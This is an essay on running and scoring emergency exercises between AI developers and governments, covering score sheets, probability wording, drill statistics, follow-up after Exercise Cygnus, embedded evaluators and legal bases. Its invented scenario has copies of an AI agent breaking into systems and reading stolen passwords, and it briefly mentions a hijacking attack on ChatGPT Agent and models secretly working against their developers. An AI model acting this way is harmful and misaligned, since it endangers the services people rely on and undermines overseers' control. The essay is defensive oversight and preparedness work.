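A stated probability is harder to score. If the engineers put the chance of further break-ins at one in ten and another break-in occurs, their estimate may still have been right. Over many drills, evaluators can check whether events given a one-in-ten chance happen about a tenth of the time.

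The sending time runs from when the assessment is written to when it leaves the company. The assessment should count as sent only when the message contains the finding and the main doubt. Otherwise a company could meet the target by sending "we are investigating an incident" within two minutes.

To score receipt, evaluators record whether the named decision-maker read or heard the assessment before deciding, and whether it still contained the critical facts. They can test the earlier steps in delivering it more often. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Oversight of Radiological Emergency Response Programs* (2015) proposes judging the authorities around nuclear plants by what they can do instead of by their plans. Testers would call a county's communications centre at random times of day and night, with a provisional target of 90% of calls answered. Whoever takes a message would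 have 15 minutes to reach the officials who decide.

To test understanding, an evaluator asks the minister what the engineers think has happened, what they are unsure of, and what the options were. The best time to ask is just after the minister signs and before anyone comments, because asking about doubts earlier could prompt the minister to look for them. The minister may consult the paper but has to answer in their own words.

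The answer to the question about doubts needs to give both the probability that a judgement is true and the analysts' confidence in reaching it, which Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) separate in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*. Engineers might estimate a one-in-ten chance of further break-ins after reading every log, or after reading only two extracts. In the second case, new logs could easily change the estimate, and a minister who knows this may prefer an order that is easy to reverse.

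The NRC proposal has a simpler comprehension test. A caller names an emergency class and asks the duty officer what it means and what the officer must do. The provisional target is 90% correct answers, or 75% for officials further along the chain. In an AI exercise, the marking key has to come from the scenario, because each AI assessment is new and officials can't memorise its meaning in advance as they can the definition of an emergency class.

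Evaluators judge whether the minister used the assessment by reading the reasons the minister records when signing. In them, the minister should correctly state the finding and the main doubt about it, and explain why the chosen option is better than at least one other. A minister who rejects the engineers' advice should also explain what outweighed it.

The score must not depend on whether the minister did what the engineers recommended. Under such a rule, Governor Thornburgh would have scored zero at Three Mile Island for questioning the mistaken advice to evacuate, and a minister who signed the company's proposal without reading it would get full marks. Officials would soon learn that agreeing scores well, and a developer's recommendation would carry almost the force of an instruction, even though it may serve the developer's own interests. The NRC proposal avoids this by having evaluators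 check whether the authorities consulted a technical adviser, and whether the adviser reviewed the plant's recommendation and added to it where necessary. However, officials could meet these criteria while ignoring what the adviser said.

Recorded reasons can also be a formality. A minister can write "having carefully considered the technical advice" whether or not the advice affected the decision. Evaluators can ask the minister what the engineers would have had to report to change it. A minister who left the service running because the chance of further break-ins was one in ten should be able to say roughly what chance would have justified closing it. If no finding could have changed the decision, either the case was very one-sided or the minister didn't use the assessment.

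### A filled-in score sheet

The sheet below comes from an invented run of the eight-hour exercise. Before the 8:00 decision, the engineers advise cutting the agents' outside connections. After they discover the second break-in at 8:40, they advise closing the whole service.

| Step | Target | Assessment for the 8:00 decision | Correction after 8:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | Written within 30 minutes of the log lines, with every critical fact and nothing false | 27 minutes, four facts of four. Pass | 12 minutes, three facts of three. Pass |
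| Sent | Leaves the company within 15 minutes | 12 minutes, nine of them with the lawyer. Pass | 5 minutes. Pass |
| Received | Minister has it before deciding, or by 9:25 for the correction, with the critical facts intact | Minister reads the paper at 7:35; the doubt about other copies is on page two. Pass | Minister hears it by telephone at 9:19. Pass |
| Understood | Minister restates the finding, the uncertainty and the options | Options only; the minister believes that criminals have the passwords and that the company has stopped its agent. Fail | All three. Pass |
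| Used | Recorded reasons deal with the finding and its uncertainty | Minister cuts the connections "to keep the criminals out". Fail | Minister refuses to close the service: the cut already prevents new break-ins, and forty hospitals would cancel operations. Pass |

At eight o'clock the minister followed the engineers' advice exactly but failed the last step, which scores whether the assessment was used, because the decision was based on the logistics firm's story about criminals. The minister passed that step an hour and a half later, despite rejecting the engineers' advice.

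The doubt about the other copies was in the paper, so the evaluators record a failure to understand. If the agency had cut that doubt from the paper, the evaluators would have recorded a failure of receipt and looked at the agency's editing. They have to keep every version of the text to tell the two failures apart.

The sheet shows eight passes out of ten. Reporting only "80%" would hide that the minister made the main decision of the night without knowing that other copies of the agent might hold the passwords. The nuclear performance indicator has the same weakness. The report should give the result for each step separately and state how often the whole path worked, which here was once in two attempts.

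### What a few exercises can establish about a rate

Suppose that each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that the whole path works is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. For the path to work 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 97.9% of the time.

The steps may not be independent. A tired night shift may take longer to send an assessment and write a vague one that the duty officer is more likely to misunderstand. The path works 90% of the time if all the failures fall on the same nights, but only 50% if no two failures fall on the same night.

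Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact overall rate, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each rate covers only cases in which the earlier steps worked and people had to use the message those steps produced. Separate drills rarely meet this condition because they usually start from a clear message that a planner wrote during the day. Their success rates are probably too high for a message that an engineer wrote at three in the morning.

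Ten full exercises would be a large programme, but too few to estimate precisely how often the path works. If it works in nine of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to over 99%. The method sets the lower limit there because a path with a true rate of 55.5% would still work in at least nine of ten exercises about 2.5% of the time.

It takes 29 successes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a team's true success rate is above 90%. A team that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance of 29 successes in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047) and a 5.2% chance of 28. If the team fails once, it needs 46 attempts in all. Even a team with a true rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 attempts without a failure.

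At one exercise every two years, 29 results would take 58 years. Monthly drills would take about two and a half years, though some duty officers would change jobs in that time. Rates therefore have to come from small, frequent drills, such as calling the institute's duty officer at a random hour, reading out a short assessment and asking the officer to explain it back.

The rare large exercises are better for discovering failures. One lost message proves that the path can lose messages, and exercising the whole path can expose faults between organisations that no single drill covers. If a fault occurs on three nights in ten, three large exercises have about a 66% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.7³).

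The NRC proposal recommends a similar shift, with monthly communication tests and a decision-making exercise twice a year. It points out that one success may only mean that the most skilled person was on shift. Under assumptions the proposal calls illustrative, the federal oversight budget would have to grow by about a quarter, or more than $9 million. Even with monthly tests, an authority that passes 22 of 24 in two years meets the 90% target, but its true pass rate could be anywhere from 73% to 99%.

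### How people read words of probability

Much of what the minister has to restate is uncertainty, which engineers often express in words such as "likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how well readers understand such words. They gave 924 volunteers, mostly members of the Australian public, eight sentences adapted from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer had in mind. The US intelligence agencies' official table defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%.

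The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four formats and measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% |
| A link to the official table | 39% |
| Numbers that appear when the reader points at the word | 40% |
| Numbers in brackets after the word | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link opened the table. A minister with ten minutes would probably be no more likely to consult a glossary at the back of an agency's paper. The volunteers' best estimates also varied more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of 20.7 percentage points) than for "likely" (13.0). This matters here because the engineers may well express their doubt as "it is unlikely that other copies have used the passwords".

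A larger experiment gave similar results in other languages. According to Fordham University, the psychologist David Budescu and his collaborators asked over 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%, but the vast majority of readers took it to mean around 70%. The share of readers who understood the most extreme words as intended doubled when the sentences also included numbers.

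Experts cannot assume that everyone understands "likely" in the same way. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, reports that people tend to be fairly consistent in their own use of probability words but differ widely from one another. So if a stand-in understands the engineers' wording perfectly, that is little evidence that the minister would. In medicine, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled results from 24 studies and found that interpretations of "very likely" averaged 84% and those of "rare" averaged 10%, also with wide variation.

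Official tables also disagree on what "likely" means. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. A company that followed the US intelligence table could call a 58% chance "likely" when writing to an agency that reserves the word for at least 66%.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built tables of probability words from the way people already interpret them, and readers understood these better than the official tables. This is sensible for a government that has the time, but in a message sent at 3 a.m. it is easier to put the number in the sentence. Analysts often resist this because a figure looks like a measurement. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that had the same worry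 when it began adding figures such as "(1/10)" in 2004, but its members got used to them.

None of these volunteers had to decide whether to close a service or keep it running. The experiments show how readers interpreted a sentence, but a minister could interpret the number correctly and still ignore it.

### Deciding with and without the assessment

Recorded reasons can never fully prove that a group used the assessment, because people can sincerely give reasons that did not influence their decisions. A stronger test compares decisions. The planners pair groups of similar seniority and knowledge of AI, then draw lots to decide which group in each pair receives the engineers' assessment. Both groups receive the logistics firm's report, the hospitals' warning and the same three options. If the groups with the assessment choose the same options for the same reasons as the groups without it,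 the assessment made no detectable difference.

The same design can compare two formats. One set of groups might read that further break-ins are "unlikely", and the other that they are "unlikely (about 10%), based on two partial logs". The planners then compare the groups' restatements and decisions. The design does not test whether the message would have arrived, because the planners deliver it by hand.

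A useful comparison needs more people than most exercises have. Suppose 40 officials decide individually, 20 with the assessment and 20 without it, and 12 of those with it cut the connections but only six of those without it do. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in nine. If the true shares were 60% and 30%, the planners would need about 42 officials on each side for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. When officials decide in groups, each group counts once, so the test would need about 84 groups.

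No government has that many ministers, but governments all have many deputies, private secretaries and officials on training courses. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, recruited 1,894 national security officials for research on how they judge uncertainty, so a large sample is possible when the task is short.

The closest existing experiments test the format of assessments. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports surveys in which national security professionals read scenarios with probability assessments. Those who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering more information. This contradicts the common fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. It is less clear that numbers would have helped our minister, because waiting for more information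 can itself be the risky choice while another copy of the agent is breaking in.

However, the same study found that putting probabilities in numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, especially if they estimated poorly. An engineer who writes "10%" may therefore communicate more clearly but less accurately. Training seems to help, since two minutes of it significantly improved officials' performance in Friedman's later study. Drills could include that training, as long as the evaluators keep checking the engineers' figures against what happens.

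### Whether exercises improve or predict real performance

There is little evidence that exercises improve the response to real emergencies. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, call this research underdeveloped and say it rests on a few studies, mainly in hospitals and among first responders. Their own review, of how to design better exercises, found 15 relevant studies. Ten of these covered a single exercise, and only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* narrowed 5,578 search results to ten papers that reported an evaluation of a health emergency exercise.

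Other studies find that exercises increase participants' knowledge and confidence and expose gaps in plans. Despite these benefits, a duty officer who took part in an exercise may still fail to answer the telephone.

The Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, which killed 22 people, gave researchers a rare chance to study a real response soon after exercises. Health services in the city had held two that March, a tabletop exercise called Elsa and one called Socrates, in which hospitals and ambulance services practised distributing casualties in real time. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, all but seven of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

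| Survey result | Exercised | Not exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how well personal training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Rating of their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Rating of their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Said their main role was clear | 92% | 90% |

Only the difference in training was larger than chance would easily explain. Skryabina and colleagues conclude that they have "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, but their survey recorded people's opinions of themselves, and the two groups barely differed on the response itself. The comparison could also have missed a real benefit, because it was small and because staff who had practised helped colleagues who had not, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

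The interviews are more persuasive where people described particular decisions. One participant had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, did so that night, and believed it saved lives. The health services also used a plan for distributing casualties that was still in development. Another interviewee said they would not have risked it without the confidence Socrates gave them. The interviewees had reason to value the exercise, but investigators could check claims like these against hospital records, unlike reports of feeling prepared.

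Of the 28 people who took part in Socrates, 24 said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who took part in Elsa, the tabletop exercise. This gives some support to practising in real time, although eight people attended both exercises and Elsa drew mainly commanders. The attack also came only two months after the exercises. One interviewee, who had "panicked for the first couple of minutes" before finding a card with instructions, doubted that it would have gone as well six months later.

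An exercise could improve a team even if its score does not predict how the team will do in an emergency. Testing whether scores are predictive would require scoring many organisations in exercises and then, by the same measures, in real incidents. None of the health studies does this. Some organisers rule out such use from the start. *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes eight runs of a nuclear crisis exercise with nearly 150 people and explains that CSIS did not design them to produce replicable, quantifiable results.

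Comparisons of earlier games with later events are rare, and they show how much a game's results depend on its assumptions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, RAND researchers reexamined eight years of wargames about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Russian forces had often won hard-fought successes in the games. In Ukraine, the Russian army was worse trained and equipped than expected, had supply problems from very early on, and became stuck in a long war.

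The games were about a different war, and their designers had assumed that Moscow would prepare for it more seriously. Their results could still be right about the Baltic states. Gentile and colleagues recommend explaining a game's assumptions, and why they matter, to everyone who will draw lessons from it. For an AI exercise, this means the scores should come with a list of everything the planners supplied, such as complete logs within minutes or a developer willing to call. Japan's nuclear exercises before 2011 assumed a working off-site centre, so a high score in one of them would have predicted little about Fukushima.

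### Gamed scores, lenient evaluators and self-assessment

Every measure on the score sheet can improve without any improvement in the response. A company can put its best engineer on shift in the announced fortnight, which random timing would prevent. An agency can coach the minister to answer any question about doubts with "the engineers are not certain", so the marking key needs to require the specific doubt. A private office can keep a template of reasons that mentions uncertainty and hospitals, so planners can occasionally use a scenario in which the usual reasons don't apply, such as one where no hospital depends on the service.

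Targets can distort behaviour even if nobody cheats. A team with 30 minutes to write its assessment may stop at 29 and leave a question unanswered that it could have answered by 35. Evaluators should therefore record the actual times and what the team left out, and avoid reducing either to a pass or fail too early.

Evaluators differ in strictness. The NRC proposal draws on 288 after-action reports on exercises around nuclear plants from 1999 to 2012. The average number of weaknesses needing correction ranged from 1.03 per exercise in one FEMA region to 11.20 in another. A gap this large suggests that some evaluators recorded weaknesses that others left out, though authorities in the second region may have been worse prepared. If evaluators in an AI programme varied this much, differences between developers' results might mainly reflect who evaluated them.

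Two evaluators can mark the same restatements separately, but some of their agreement will be due to chance. Suppose each of them passes 20 of 25 restatements and they agree on 21, or 84%. Two people who each passed 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The evaluators' agreement is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, (84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.5, and the marking key needs work.

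Evaluators who work for the developer, or who hope to be invited back, have a reason to score leniently. A government institute has a similar conflict of interest when it scores an exercise in which its own duty officer failed to answer. The institute can score the developer, but someone else should score the institute's part in the exercise.

The Manchester survey shows that self-ratings can establish little on their own. A self-critique like the one nuclear plants write is still useful because it can reveal that a company has misunderstood the measures. For example, a company that marks "received" as a pass because it has a delivery receipt has misunderstood the third step.

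Under the NRC proposal, an authority that immediately notices its own mistake may restart the task without penalty. That rewards honesty and gives people useful practice. But in an exercise that tests the whole path from assessment to decision, evaluators should record both attempts and count only the first towards the success rate, because in a real incident a minister who misunderstood the assessment could not make the decision again.

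## Getting the findings fixed and the exercises repeated

In the invented run of the eight-hour exercise, the minister cut the agents' outside connections while believing that only criminals had the stolen passwords. The doubt about the other copies of the agent was on page two of the agency's paper. If the after-action report records this as "communication could be improved", nobody will know what to change or be able to check later whether anyone changed it.

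### Turning a finding into a correction

The organisers first have to establish the cause. Suppose the evaluators' saved versions of the text show that the engineers opened their message with the doubt. The agency's template begins with legal powers and background, so the doubt moved to the second page, and no engineer saw the finished paper.

| Part of the plan | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
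|---|---|---|
| Finding | The briefing was unclear | The minister did not know that other copies could read the passwords |
| Cause | Time pressure | The template puts technical doubts on page two, and no engineer checked the paper |
| Correction | Remind staff to write clearly | The main doubt goes in the first paragraph, with a number, and an engineer confirms it by telephone |
| Owner | The agency and the developer | The head of the agency's incident desk, by name |
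| Deadline | As soon as practicable | 30 days |
| Proof of completion | The owner reports that it is done | The new template, and five papers that staff wrote with it in night drills |
| Retest | The next exercise | Five officials who don't know the scenario read one paper each and restate the doubt |

One person should be responsible for the correction, even though it involves two organisations. The head of the incident desk cannot order the developer's engineers to answer the phone, so the plan should also name the executive who must arrange this. Until the new template is ready, the duty officer can ring the minister's office and read out the main doubt.

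Someone other than the owner should decide when the correction is complete. A new template has to be retested to show whether it works, and the number of attempts needed depends on how often the original fault occurred. If the old paper misled half its readers and the new one is no better, five readers in a row would restate it correctly only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). For a fault that appears on one night in ten, similar confidence would take 29 nights in a row without it. Removing the cause of a rare fault, for instance by sending every warning to two offices, is usually better than trying to prove by repetition that people have become more careful.

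Deadlines also need a consequence. In *The Frontier Scenario*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional account of an AI company under the group's proposed law, a federal examiner sends the company's chief safety officer a findings letter, and the company has seven days to reply with a plan to fix the problems. It stops using the model internally while it makes the fixes, as its own published safety framework requires. A short deadline for the plan and a longer one for the fixes would suit exercises too. Where no regulator can enforce the deadlines, the organisers can at least agree beforehand to report overdue fixes to the minister and the chief executive every month.

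### What Britain did after Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the British response to an influenza pandemic. The official report, finished in July 2017, concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons. The exercise had succeeded in exposing serious weaknesses more than two years before a real pandemic.

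The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, later heard evidence that the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020, months into the real pandemic. A cross-government board was responsible for much of the work, but the work stalled when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. A corrective action plan therefore has to specify who may take staff away from it, and who must then accept the risk in writing.

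Cygnus was of some use. Officials drafted a law after it that became a basis for the emergency legislation of March 2020. But even if the government had acted on all 22 lessons, large gaps would have remained, because the scenario was influenza and Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A smaller coronavirus exercise earlier in 2016 had led to a request for plans to quarantine people's contacts. The government therefore failed partly in following up and partly in choosing which exercise to treat as important.

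According to the Scottish Government's progress report, Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan stating who will do what within six months of it, unless national security prevents this.

Exercise Pegasus was the first large test of these reforms. On three core days between 18 September and 30 October 2025, participants dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Pegasus was a Tier 1 exercise, which NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* defines as a national exercise in which ministers take part and the government activates its crisis committee, COBR. The organisers prepared with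 a tabletop exercise, Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that feedback from 17 local emergency partnerships included complaints about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, and that the organisers planned to use this feedback in designing the Pegasus scenario.

The government acted on the findings from Pegasus much faster than it had on those from Cygnus. In March 2026, less than five months after the exercise's last core day, it replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with one that drew on the early findings. The measures in the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* include reviewing every department's pandemic plan, drafting an emergency bill that covers all kinds of pathogen, and checking that decision-makers can get the data they need quickly.

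Publication has been slower. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report for winter 2026, at least 13 months after the last core day. Hallett had recommended three months. Ministers planned a fourth phase on recovery for 2026, which may explain some of the delay. The strategy draws on lessons from Covid-19 as well as Pegasus, so until the findings are public, outsiders cannot match each weakness Pegasus exposed to a correction, or see which weaknesses have none.

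Two British practices would transfer easily to AI exercises. Each year, the health protection agency UKHSA (2025) gives its advisory board a paper that reports new lessons alongside progress on the previous year's, so that the old ones aren't forgotten. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations, and the office was still updating that dashboard in November 2026.

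Three years between exercises is too long for AI. If a quarter of the people between the engineer and the minister change jobs each year, only about 42% are still there after three years (0.75³). Developers will also have released many new models by then. A yearly exercise of the whole path from engineer to minister, with monthly calls to the duty officer, would be a reasonable start. The organisers should also repeat the relevant part after a big change, such as a new agency taking over the role.

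### Permanent posts that carry technical advice

A better template helps only if someone in government can interpret the developer's message at any hour. Researchers have proposed several permanent arrangements, meant to fix different parts of the process that carries technical assessments to the officials who decide.

| Arrangement | Steps it mainly repairs | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
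| Evaluators or inspectors inside the company | Produced, sent | A specialist team at each developer | They adopt the company's view, or their contract stops them calling the government |
| Government technical institute with a direct line to ministers | Received, understood | Specialists, computing power and a night rota | The line depends on one trusted expert |
| AI emergency unit | Received, used | Permanent staff who may wait years for an emergency | Other work takes its staff, or departments ignore it |
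| Staffed hotline | Received | Five or six people for each post | Nobody knows the number, or the person answering can't judge the call |
| Protected channels for employees | Produced, sent | Investigators and legal protection | People fear for their jobs, or know only part of the story |

Nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at plants, and Wasil and colleagues propose the same for AI companies whose systems affect national security. An inspector with access to the logs could recognise a break-in that the night shift had mistaken for a test fault, and could call the institute before the company's lawyer had finished reading a contract. The fictional company in the *Frontier Scenario* has a resident team of ten to twelve and is the twelfth developer covered by the law, so teams of that size at all twelve developers would require up to 144 inspectors. At an assumed $300,000 each per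 year, they would cost up to about $43 million a year.

People who spend years inside a company may start to share its assumptions, or hope to work there. The NRC has long limited how many years an inspector may stay at one plant. But rotation also removes experienced examiners, who in the same fictional account are valuable partly because they notice that an internal test that used to take six weeks now takes two. Staggered terms would keep some of that memory. Resident inspectors also go home in the evening, so an exercise that starts at 2 a.m. should test who calls them.

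Government institutes can already find security flaws that a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US institute, CAISI, found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI had time to explore, and OpenAI gave it access under a voluntary agreement. An institute called in during an emergency at night would not have that time and might not have the access.

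Chatham House, a British think tank, proposes giving the institutes a formal role in crises and placing their staff close to the centres of political power. This would help most with understanding, because an institute could question the developer's account before a minister reads it. But ministers with direct access to experts tend to rely on the one they like, and if that person is ill or wrong, they have no other source of technical advice. Planners can test for this by declaring the expert unreachable at 5 a.m. and seeing who takes over.

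The emergency unit that Wasil and colleagues describe would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. In the invented case, it could stop the agency's lawyers from drafting an order based on a news report while an assessment was on its way. Judging by Cygnus, the unit would be most likely to fail because a ministry moved its staff to other work in a quiet year. Regular exercises give such a unit something to do and make its absence noticeable.

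A hotline is the cheapest of these. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.4 people working 38 hours each, or five or six allowing for leave and training. Wasil and colleagues want the staff to be able to recognise an AI emergency, which makes recruitment harder. A general duty officer with a list of questions and a specialist on call would be a workable compromise.

Employees may know what their company has not reported. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular government interviews with employees, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. If everyone on a team is interviewed every few months, attending an interview doesn't reveal who raised a concern.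 A single employee may have misread the situation, so officials should question the company before treating a report as a finding.

Legal protection may not be enough to make people talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an engineer who has read about them may hesitate to call an evaluator in an emergency. Companies could reduce that hesitation by writing down which emergency disclosures they will never punish.

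A government that can afford only one of these should start with a hotline linked to an on-call specialist, because the inspector, the whistleblower and the developer all need someone to answer when they call.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. By late November, both companies had named evaluators, but OpenAI had granted much less access than Altman had promised.

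| Evaluator | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Testing models and safeguards | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
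| METR, at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | It cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access to training, decisions and staff, and says they can report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business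 with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic would prefer state or pooled funding in the long run and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. An NPR story, reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects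 to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams.

The assessment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, is fair: the four evaluators are credible and no law forced OpenAI to admit them, but the result still falls short of Altman's promise. The newsletter also notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

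The more important gap for emergencies is that none of the four tasks, as OpenAI and the evaluators have described them, is to warn a government. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule is tolerable for a report due in four months, but an evaluator who hears about copied passwords at 2:30 a.m. needs to know whether it also forbids calling the institute. The contract should answer that question in one sentence, and an exercise should test whether the evaluators know the answer.

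### Who can require an exercise

None of the current AI rules appears to require a developer to rehearse an emergency with a government.

| Basis | What it asks of developers | Drills with government? | If a developer refuses to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary practice | Whatever the two sides agree | Only by agreement | Nothing happens |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitoring of models, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None reported | The accord is voluntary |
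| California and New York laws | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No apparent requirement | The penalties apply to other duties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessment, incident reports, and access to models on demand | No apparent requirement | The Commission can enforce only the existing duties |
| US nuclear licence | An exercise every two years before federal evaluators | Yes | The regulator can ultimately shut the plant |

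Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes its pledge on outside evaluators, which concerns the companies' safety practices in general. A company could meet the pledge without phoning a government office. The state laws do not fill this gap. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors and respond to critical incidents, but it does not make them hire an auditor or practise the response.

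Governments could add exercises using legal tools they already have. EU rules already oblige banks to test their crisis communication plans, and the next version of the Code of Practice could include a similar clause. A ministry that buys a developer's services can write an exercise into the contract. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A settlement in that case could include exercises, though only for OpenAI.

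Those who favour compulsory exercises argue that volunteers are an unrepresentative sample. If four of six developers take part and all do well, the public learns nothing about the other two, which may have had reasons to stay away. A common requirement would also let evaluators compare companies on the same measures. The results of the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 support this view. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found better testing for flaws but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies, could not tell whether they would have made the improvements without the commitments.

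The main argument for voluntary exercises is that companies will be more candid. A company that expects a fine will send its lawyers and its best staff, but one that volunteers may let officials watch an ordinary shift. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, similarly argues that companies should try rough versions of safety practices early and revise them often, because waiting for mature standards could take decades. A detailed exercise rule written in 2026 might fix in law a scenario that no longer matters in 2028. The burden on small firms is also a valid objection to requiring exercises. An exercise that needs 1,500 hours of staff time takes about 20 minutes per employee at a company of 5,000 people, but 25 hours per employee at a company of 60.

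Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts to rate 11 types of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts rated voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits as among the least. They answered in early 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and were partly judging what was politically feasible. They did not rate exercises, which are cheaper than audits and don't decide whether a company may release a model.

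A law could meet the objection about cost by applying the requirement only to the largest developers, as the state laws already do with many of their duties. It could meet the objection about adaptation by requiring an exercise each year and leaving the scenario to the organisers. The objection about candour is harder to meet. The best available answer is the nuclear rule, under which a weakness counts against a plant mainly if the plant fails to report it, and an AI law could copy that rule. Until such a law exists, governments should run voluntary exercises and publish which developers they invited and which accepted.

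### Publishing the results

The dispute over publishing after-action reports is similar. The government released the Cygnus report only in October 2020, after a legal campaign by a doctor, Moosa Qureshi. Officials had already had it for three years, but publishing it earlier would have let members of Parliament, hospitals and care homes ask which of the 22 lessons were still outstanding. AI developers, too, can learn from another company's mistakes only if they hear about them.

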